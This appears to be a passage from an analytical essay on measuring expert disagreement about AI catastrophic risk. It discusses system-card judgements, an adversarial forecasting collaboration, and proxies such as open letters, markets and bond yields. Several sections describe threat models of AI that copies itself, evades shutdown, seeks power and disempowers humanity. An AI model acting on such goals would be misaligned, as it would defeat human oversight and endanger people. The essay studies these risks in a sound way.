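These figures are compatible with near-agreement or with wide disagreement. Suppose there were 13 experts. If the other 11 all gave a 2, the standard deviation would be 0.36. If six of them gave a 0 and five gave a 2, the median would still be 2, but the standard deviation would be 1.19. In the first case nearly everyone found the model moderately helpful, while in the second almost half found it useless. (Standard deviation also treats every step on the scale as equal, which is doubtful, so the full list of ratings would be more informative.)

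Anthropic had decided to treat a median rating of at least 2 as meaningful evidence that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A higher threshold concerned new weapons far deadlier than known ones. For that threshold, Anthropic looked for a rating of 4, which compares the model to a world-leading specialist, from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. Four such ratings from a panel of 13 would not be enough.

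Sometimes the fields those four assessors work in matter more than their number. Several experts observed that the model helps users most in the areas they know least about. One warned that this impression may partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field. For example, a synthetic biologist might give the model's virology advice a 3, while a virologist, who can see its errors, might give it a 1. Publishing each rater's field alongside their rating would let readers check for this pattern.

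### A "much less clear" judgement

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 also fell below the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross the threshold came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three generalist biologists and three plant-disease specialists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all three specialists' teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could replace specialist knowledge on at least some tasks.

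Six teams are too few to measure this precisely. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is evidence against a very large advantage for the specialists, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

However, Anthropic also found that the model was weak at open-ended invention and often built on a user's flawed plan instead of challenging it. Two people could accept all of these findings and still disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold if they weighed them differently.

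The cards don't show whether the biology experts disagreed more about Mythos 5 than about Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that two of them rated Mythos 5 as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, but gives no median. It also changed the higher threshold from models that "significantly help" attackers to models that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. A change in Anthropic's verdict could therefore be due to the model, the assessors or the threshold's definition.

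"Much less clear" could mean that the assessors were each unsure, like the unanimous panel described earlier, or that they disagreed, like the split panel. If they were each unsure, the company needs evidence that would make everyone surer, but if they disagreed, it needs to find out why some were much more worried than others.

In a September 2026 system card for two later models, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without numbers, readers can't tell from descriptions like these how far the estimate moved or whether all the assessors moved together.

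### What individual credences would add

METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let staff give any percentage. An invented example shows how much percentages could reveal. Six assessors estimate the chance that each of two successive models meets a threshold:

| Assessor | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 15% |
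| C | 2% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 25% |
| E | 20% | 35% |
| F | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 12% | 25% |
| Standard deviation, points | 16 | 12 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 1.8 | 0.7 |

A company that asked assessors only whether the chance was above 50% would report "0 of 6" both times. The credences show that the average estimate doubled and the assessors moved closer together on both scales. They also show that A's odds grew about 22-fold while F's stayed the same, so the company could ask both why.

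This comparison needs a matched panel and the same question, even when the policy threshold changes. If the company also published each person's field and how long they had used the model, their answers would be easier to interpret. The company should record their probability estimates before any discussion and again after any follow-up.

Publishing individual credences could make people less frank. In a group of 16, colleagues may guess who gave the highest number, and an employee who expects that number to appear in a news story may give a lower one. An outside evaluator could instead collect the answers and publish them in order of size, without names or job titles. Anthropic has already given METR its survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations in confidence, so also sharing the answers would be a small step.

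## Does structured debate close the gap, and where does the gap lie?

Individual credences show how far apart people are, but not why, or whether discussion would bring them closer. One way to find out is an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views learn to state each other's case fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, which covered AI in general up to 2100, not a named model.

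### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. The institute started looking for them by getting recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute picked people for their opposing views, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

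The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

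| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds. The median concerned participant still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the median sceptic did.

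The debate may have caused little of even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited a new understanding of an argument, which was about how often other species died out after humans arose. The project had no control group that followed the news without debating, so the participants' stated reasons are the only evidence of why they changed their estimates.

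Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, because in a final survey each group's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

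Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields rarely abandoned their theories either, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which could be progress even if neither side's overall credence changed.

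### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate question on two measures. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

Suppose Q is the event that independent evaluators find, by 2030, that an AI model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. A worried forecaster thinks Q has a 50% chance of happening, and a sceptical forecaster gives it 10%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are:

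| | Worried | Sceptical | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 | 3.5 |
| If Q happens | 40% | 5.5% | 34.5 | 2.4 |
| If Q doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 3.1 |

If the chance of Q is 30%, the average of the two forecasters' answers, the expected gap is 0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 17 points. Q is a convergent crux because learning whether it happens is expected to shrink the gap from 24 points to 17. But if Q happens, the gap grows to 34.5 points, because the worried forecaster's credence rises by 15 points and the sceptic's by only 4.5. Measured in log-odds, the gap shrinks whether or not Q happens.

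The expected gap depends heavily on whose probability for Q is used. It is 22 percentage points with the worried forecaster's 50%, and 12 with the sceptic's 10%. Neither forecaster expects their own credence to change on average, but each expects the other's to move towards theirs. The worried forecaster expects the sceptic to rise to an average of 3%, while the sceptic expects the worried forecaster to fall to an average of 13%. If they agreed on the probability of Q, and the same person would be more worried whatever the answer, the expected gap in percentage points would equal today's. So a question can be a convergent crux in percentage points only if the two forecasters assign different probabilities to its answer.

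Rosenberg and colleagues instead average the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 1 and 1/9, so the combined probability of Q is 25% and the expected gap is 15.75 points. They also measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, based on how much each person's forecasting score would improve by adopting the other's credence if the other were right.

The value of information is equivalent to the expected fall in a person's entropy, the logarithmic measure of uncertainty mentioned earlier. To compare people with different starting credences, Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the most that person could learn, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, Q would remove on average about 11% of each forecaster's uncertainty. By this measure Q matters equally to both, although the worried forecaster's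 credence would move 15 points either way and the sceptic's would most likely move half a point.

### The best short-term question

From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. It was the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

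For the pair with the median result, learning whether the finding had happened was expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. The sceptic, under the alias Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would barely change the risk estimate either way. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it happened and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The gap would therefore grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19.

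The published fall of 1.2 points is slightly too high. Using Rosenberg and colleagues' combined probability of 22.17% for the finding, the weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points, a fall of 1 point. Their figure of 21.48 points matches the result of applying the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that one of the best questions they found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

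Most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators did not find these abilities by 2030. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find them, but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if that happened. Some concerned participants would find the same discovery reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. A dangerous-capability test can therefore create disagreement among people who are equally worried about AI.

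Answers to other questions would push the groups apart. The concerned participants would be much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI pursue its developers' intended goals) halved their estimates of the risk, but most sceptics wouldn't change their estimates. The most informative short-term question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

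Several common topics of debate barely affected risk estimates. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year up to 2030, or if the law required AI to be tested before deployment. Participants were split on much faster growth. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

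Events before 2030 could still change the disagreement more than these results suggest. Participants considered each question separately, so nobody knows how they would respond if several alarming things happened together. Low estimates also limit how much people can expect their views to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

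Unclear wording is another problem, because someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a model fighting off a government's attempts to switch it off, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the criteria. Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, argued that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others because meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

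Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030. A question can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until its deadline, and the best crux would narrow the gap mainly if it resolved "no". To check whether participants revise their estimates as they said they would, the institute would have to ask the same 22 people again.

### Disagreement beyond 2030

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

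The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before companies and governments adopted new systems. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone. The concerned participants thought that AI could act through people and computer networks without robots, and that many different goals would give it a reason to take resources from humans.

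The difficulty of killing every human explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%.

The groups were closer on a broader set of severe outcomes, which also included AI halving the human population or making people's lives very unhappy:

| At least one severe outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
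|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The kind of harm and its timing both contribute to the gap between the groups, and their relative importance depends on the scale. In log-odds, broadening the outcome without changing the date reduces the gap from 5.3 to 1.9, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 0.4. In percentage points, broadening the outcome widens the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the period then narrows it to 10. The last row therefore doesn't show that the groups disagree mostly about timing. Forecasters also haven't proved their accuracy over anything close to a thousand years.

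Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

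This contrast may reflect the positions participants were defending more than the participants themselves. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. To find out whether concerned participants generally trust long arguments more, researchers would have to test them on subjects other than AI.

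People with very different credences didn't always disagree about policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high.

### Splitting an estimate into steps

Another way to locate disagreement is to break a risk into steps, as Righetti did for bioterrorism. Each person gives a probability for every step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies six probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report published their own probabilities, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%.

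The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with those of an invented sceptic:

| Step | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 60% | 1.1 |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
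| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| All six steps | 5.1% | 0.09% | About 60 |

The totals differ about sixtyfold, which is the product of the ratios for the six steps. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gap comes from whether AI could disempower humanity and a third from how hard it is to build safely. The first two steps account for just 2%, so even a long debate about how fast AI is improving might not bring these two people much closer. Evidence that society can contain a dangerous system would help them far more.

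The choice of steps can raise or lower the final estimate. Someone who says 80% at each of six steps, when 90% would be more accurate, ends up with 26% instead of 53%. Long chains also tend to leave out other routes to the same disaster. A chain can list either steps towards catastrophe or requirements for survival. Six steps towards catastrophe with a 50% chance each give a total risk of 1.6%, while six requirements for survival with a 90% chance each leave a 47% risk that at least one will fail. Among Rosenberg and colleagues' participants, sceptics stressed how many things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants stressed how many would have to go right. In a fairer exercise, everyone would estimate both chains and explain any mismatch.

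### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests another source of disagreement. Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which its own results contradict.)

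People who knew the concept better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in those answers. The difference looks more striking for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

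Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. But worry about AI could also lead people to read about it. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and tend to be worried, so even a few of them could produce part of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Sceptics who had read the arguments and dismissed them may also not have bothered to reply.

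Even if learning the concepts did make people more worried, that wouldn't show that the worry is justified. People who know the vocabulary of astrology probably believe in it more than most, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Still, a low estimate of the risk from someone who has never considered how an AI might resist shutdown deserves less weight than one from someone who has.

Field also tested cause more directly in a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to establish any effect. Reading a short passage is also very different from learning a field, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics provide a stronger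 test. They read a long series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Their median still rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so unfamiliarity can't explain much of their disagreement with the concerned group.

### Agreement without learning

A Delphi process, in which experts see the group's answers and then answer again, may produce more convergence than open debate does. But the fall in spread can't show whether anyone learned anything. Suppose five experts put the risk of an attack at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, then see the group's median of 5% and each move halfway towards it in log-odds. The standard deviation on that scale halves, from 2.4 to 1.2, although nobody has seen a new test result or heard a new argument.

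Moving towards the group's estimate can be reasonable. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish deferring to one's peers from concluding that people whose reasoning one trusts must have learned something new. An expert who knows little about viruses should probably move towards a panel of virologists. But experts may also move to avoid looking foolish, to please the organisers or to finish the last round quickly, and their estimates would look the same. If an expert with special knowledge moves for one of these reasons, the panel may lose the only estimate based on that knowledge.

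Anonymous answers remove some of this pressure. A junior researcher can keep an estimate of 40% without publicly contradicting a famous professor, and the professor can change position without embarrassment. But the group's median still pulls estimates toward it, and in a small field people may recognise each other's arguments anyway.

Recorded reasons make it easier to tell learning from conformity. If an expert moves from 20% to 8% and writes that the attack requires equipment she had overlooked, the organisers can check that reason, which they can't do if she only writes "closer to the group". In the adversarial collaboration, written reasons showed that half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates were responding to political news.

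People can also change their estimates first and invent a respectable reason afterwards, so organisers should test for conformity directly. They could adapt the test suggested earlier for the laboratory-trial panel, giving everyone the anonymous reasons but showing the group's numbers only to a random half. If those who saw the numbers converge more, a few questions whose answers the organisers already know would help show whether they moved closer to the truth or only closer to each other.

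## Can statements, company decisions, market prices or simulated experts stand in for a panel?

Recruiting and questioning a panel takes weeks or months, but arguments about a new AI model begin within hours of its release. Commentators therefore infer experts' credences from observable proxies, such as signatures, company decisions or bond prices. A proxy can measure disagreement only if people with the same credence produce the same signal and people with different credences produce different ones. To measure convergence or divergence between two dates, the proxy must also relate to credence in the same way on both dates.

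### Signatures and quotations

Whether someone signs an open letter calling for an AI slowdown depends on how much risk they will accept as well as how much they think there is. Suppose two scientists each see a 5% chance that AI development at its current pace will end in catastrophe. One signs such letters if she puts the risk above 2%, the other only if he puts it above 10%, so she signs and he doesn't. A colleague who also needs 10% but puts the risk at 60% signs as well. The two signers then have very different estimates, while the scientist who didn't sign has the same estimate as one of them.

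Researchers who agree about a risk can still differ on whether to sign an open letter about it. If 1,000 researchers all put the risk at 5%, and each signs only if the risk is above a personal threshold, then thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 20% will produce 250 signatures. A news report could describe a field split three to one, although nobody in it disagrees about the risk. If employers then start to discourage such letters and the thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 40%, a second letter will get only 125 signatures, even though everyone is as worried as before.

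"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, has the same limits. A signature doesn't show what probability the signer assigns to a catastrophe, and some people may have signed because they were concerned about jobs or the power of large companies. Those who didn't sign may have rejected the argument, disliked one sentence, worried about their employer's reaction or never seen the letter.

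Signatures are more informative when the same person is asked to sign the same text twice. Someone who refuses one year and signs the next has either become more worried or lowered their threshold for signing. Organisers could tell which by asking everyone they invite, including those who decline, how likely they think the risk is and the lowest probability at which they would sign, each time.

Press quotations also have a selection problem. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, people argued in public about how dangerous it was, but nobody sampled those quoted from a defined group of experts. Reporters tend to call people who answer quickly and hold clear views. Suppose that, of 100 security specialists, 90 put the chance of serious harm from a model at 3% to 8%, five put it below 0.1% and five put it above 50%. An article that quotes one person from each extreme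 would read the same if half the specialists held each extreme view. If the 90 all moved to 5% over the next year, a new article that chose its quotes the same way would not show the change.

### Arguments extracted from podcasts

Public statements are better evidence of why people disagree than of how much. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The models split each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker to find the premises that conflicted.

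On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. Of the underlying conflicts, 40% were over claims about cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts, and 11% over values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%.

One pair was Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain a bad one, while Yampolskiy thinks people would have no chance to recover from an existential failure.

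This pattern suggests that new tests would seldom settle such arguments directly, because a test result is a current fact. To produce agreement, a result would have to change somebody's forecast or their view of how AI causes harm.

The percentages describe pairs of arguments rather than people, and a guest who offers five pessimistic conclusions appears in five times as many pairs as a guest who offers one. The host also chose the guests. So although 106 of the 209 conclusions on existential risk were pessimistic, we can't infer that half of all experts are pessimists. Koçak and colleagues found 12 speakers who warned of a superintelligence whose goals left no place for humans, and 10 who saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Both arguments are common on the podcast, but these counts don't measure how much support each has among experts.

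The method also doesn't measure credences. Someone who thinks a 5% risk of extinction is intolerable and someone who puts the risk at 60% may both reach a "pessimistic" conclusion. Even the reasons involve some guesswork, because the language models had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

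A panel's organisers could use this map to write better questions. As well as asking for the probability of catastrophe, they could ask LeCun, Yampolskiy and a proper sample of their colleagues how likely AI is to improve too quickly for safety measures to keep up.

### Company decisions

A developer's formal decision at least applies a written policy to one named model. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra its first model at that level on 1 September.

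People at OpenAI may have become more worried between the two announcements, but the announcements can't show this, because people with very different credences can all say that they can't rule something out. The company's conclusion could also have changed even if nobody's credence did. For example, a company whose assessors put the chance at 40% in both months would reach different conclusions if it required 50% for a designation in August and 30% in September.

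A company about to release a model has to decide which safeguards to apply, a question it could previously leave open, even if its staff are no surer than they were a month earlier. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation.

The designation also describes only what the model can do. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Someone could therefore become more confident that the model is capable of serious attacks but, because access is restricted, less worried that it will contribute to one.

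Two companies can agree about a risk and still act differently. In a simple model, a company adds a safeguard if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability it assigns to its AI model being dangerous, L is what it would lose by releasing a dangerous model without the safeguard, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose both companies put p at 5% and L at $2 billion, so each expects to lose $100 million without the safeguard. The first company sells mainly to banks, which would hardly notice the safeguard, so adding it would lose the company $10 million in sales. The second sells to security engineers, who would find the safeguard very frustrating, so adding it would lose the company $500 million. Only the first company adds the safeguard.

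The first company's threshold for acting is 0.5% and the second's is 25%. If the first put p at 1% and the second put it at 60%, both would add the safeguard, and outsiders might mistake this for agreement. If a law required the safeguard, both companies would have to add it whatever they believed.

Outsiders who know a company's costs can infer something about its view of a risk from its decisions. A company that voluntarily gives up $500 million to avoid a possible $2 billion loss is acting as if the probability of that loss is at least 25%. A series of decisions by one company is easier to interpret than decisions by several, as long as its policy and costs stay the same.

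Even then, a single verdict doesn't show the spread of views behind it. Suppose a safety committee designates any model for which its members' average credence is above 50%. It would designate a model if all nine members said 55%, but also if five said 90% and four said 11%, although the members would be deeply divided in the second case.

### Crowd forecasts and bets

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities directly, so researchers don't have to infer them from actions. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. Journalists and researchers usually quote the median, which can stay the same while forecasters disagree more. Suppose five people expect general AI in 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034 and 2035. After a new model comes out, they expect it in 2027, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2060. The median is 2033 both times, but the gap between the earliest and latest dates has grown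 from four years to 33.

The width of a forecasting platform's combined forecast doesn't measure disagreement on its own, because it also includes each person's own uncertainty. The median can also move because new people have joined. The platform could avoid both problems by publishing how much individual forecasts differ among people who forecast both before and after a model's release.

Even the direction of a crowd's reaction depends on the question. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, classified 30 release dates of major AI models by whether Metaculus's median date for one definition of general AI moved earlier or later around each date. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. But on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, forecasts appeared on average to shift toward faster progress even around those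 13.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, give traders a financial reason to be accurate, but they also give richer traders more influence. If traders bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard assumption, the market price is the average of their credences weighted by wealth. A trader with $9,000 who puts an event at 1% and a trader with $1,000 who puts it at 40% produce a price of 4.9%. Any group of traders who all put it at 4.9% would produce the same price. If the richer trader withdraws $8,000, the price rises to 20.5% even though neither trader has changed their mind.

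Long horizons and extreme outcomes make prices even harder to interpret. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar payable in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today, so even someone certain of winning that dollar would pay no more than 5.5 cents for the bet. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so people who think extinction is likely have no reason to bet on it.

Trading volume may be a better guide to disagreement than price, because people who interpret an announcement differently have a reason to trade with each other. Kandel and Pearson used trading volume around company announcements as a sign of disagreement. But investors also trade to raise cash or reduce their exposure to a risk, so high volume doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree.

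### Beliefs about AI in bond prices

Government bonds attract far more money than any prediction market, and some don't repay their holders for 30 years. Their yield, the annual return that a buyer gets by holding them to maturity, depends partly on how much investors want to save. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who expect to be dead also have less reason to save. Leaving out the effects of uncertainty about growth, a simple version of the theory is:

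interest rate ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + yearly chance that money loses all value

An investor who expects human extinction and one who expects AI to make everything so abundant that nobody needs to buy anything would both push interest rates up, because money would lose all its value in either case. Their trades would look like agreement even though they disagree about the danger. With a risk aversion of 2, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate could mean that investors expect half a point more growth each year, or that they see an additional 1% yearly chance of extinction or total abundance.

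*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this logic to argue that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, because expecting either a very good or a very bad version should already have raised interest rates. That argument relies only on the level of rates, whereas Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in rates around the release of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

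They found that long-term US government bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They then compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that the probability of a change this large occurring by chance was 4% within 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% within 30 days either side. The falls were concentrated around the releases that had moved the Metaculus date earlier.

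Under the simple theory, falling yields are a strange response to faster AI progress. They imply that the average release reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or reduced the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that these effects add up to a large change. In an earlier version of the analysis, the releases of 2023 and 2024 implied that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by a total of three percentage points. Investors would have had to start out believing the chance was at least 3% a year, or about 26% over a decade, and then lower that estimate by most of its value while AI rapidly improved.

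The result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren added many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to a sample of mostly closed ones. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by a similar amount around open ones, so the overall effect was near zero. Yet Metaculus forecasts shifted similarly around both kinds of release. If yields mainly tracked beliefs about AI progress, they should also have moved similarly around both. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models, but Björkegren's list was broader.

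Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, interpret the fall in yields the opposite way, as a sign that investors expect faster growth. Faster growth raises the US government's tax revenue much more than its spending, which makes its debt safer and more valuable. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would reduce yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. The observed fall of about 0.09 points in the ten-year yield would mean that investors expected roughly 0.01 points more growth, rather than 0.05 points less.

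The explanation depends on Congress not giving away the extra revenue in tax cuts. It also doesn't obviously fit the rise in yields around open-weight releases, since those models should make workers more productive too. Andrews and Farboodi discuss another possibility, that AI's gains go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds even if growth sped up.

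Company spending suggests high expected growth. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match. This spending reflects the hopes of a few executives, while bond yields reflect the trades of pension funds, banks and foreign governments. A gap between the two might reflect real disagreement between those groups or an error in one of the economic models.

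Share prices are even harder to use because they depend on expected profits and on how investors value future money. When a developer announces that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, its shares might rise because investors see a better product, or fall because they expect lawsuits.

Bond yields may still show that a release contained news and roughly when investors learned it. They can't show how much investors disagree, because each bond has only one price at a time. They also don't separate the danger of one model from everything else investors care about.

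### Panels of language models

Language models can answer a survey in minutes, and their answers can look like a consensus. In November 2026, Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models, five times at each available setting, for about $35 in total. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0. The models' mean was also lower, at 10.2% compared with 16.2% for the researchers.

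The standard deviation of the answers was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 points among newer ones. Anyone who treated these models as experts would also conclude that opinion had converged, but newer models may agree more because they share more training data, including published surveys, or were aligned with similar methods. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements. If the correlation between them were 0.2, as in the earlier example of a staff poll, 241 models would provide about as much information as five independent respondents.

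Changing models between rounds can look like a change of opinion. The typical model's estimate was 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive. An organiser who switched to more expensive models for the second round might report growing concern, even though each model would still give the same answer.

Simulated panels sometimes match human averages much better than this, but an average places only a loose limit on disagreement. An average credence of 10% is compatible with any standard deviation from 0 to 30 points. Suppose a simulated panel accompanies the five experts from the earlier example:

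| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
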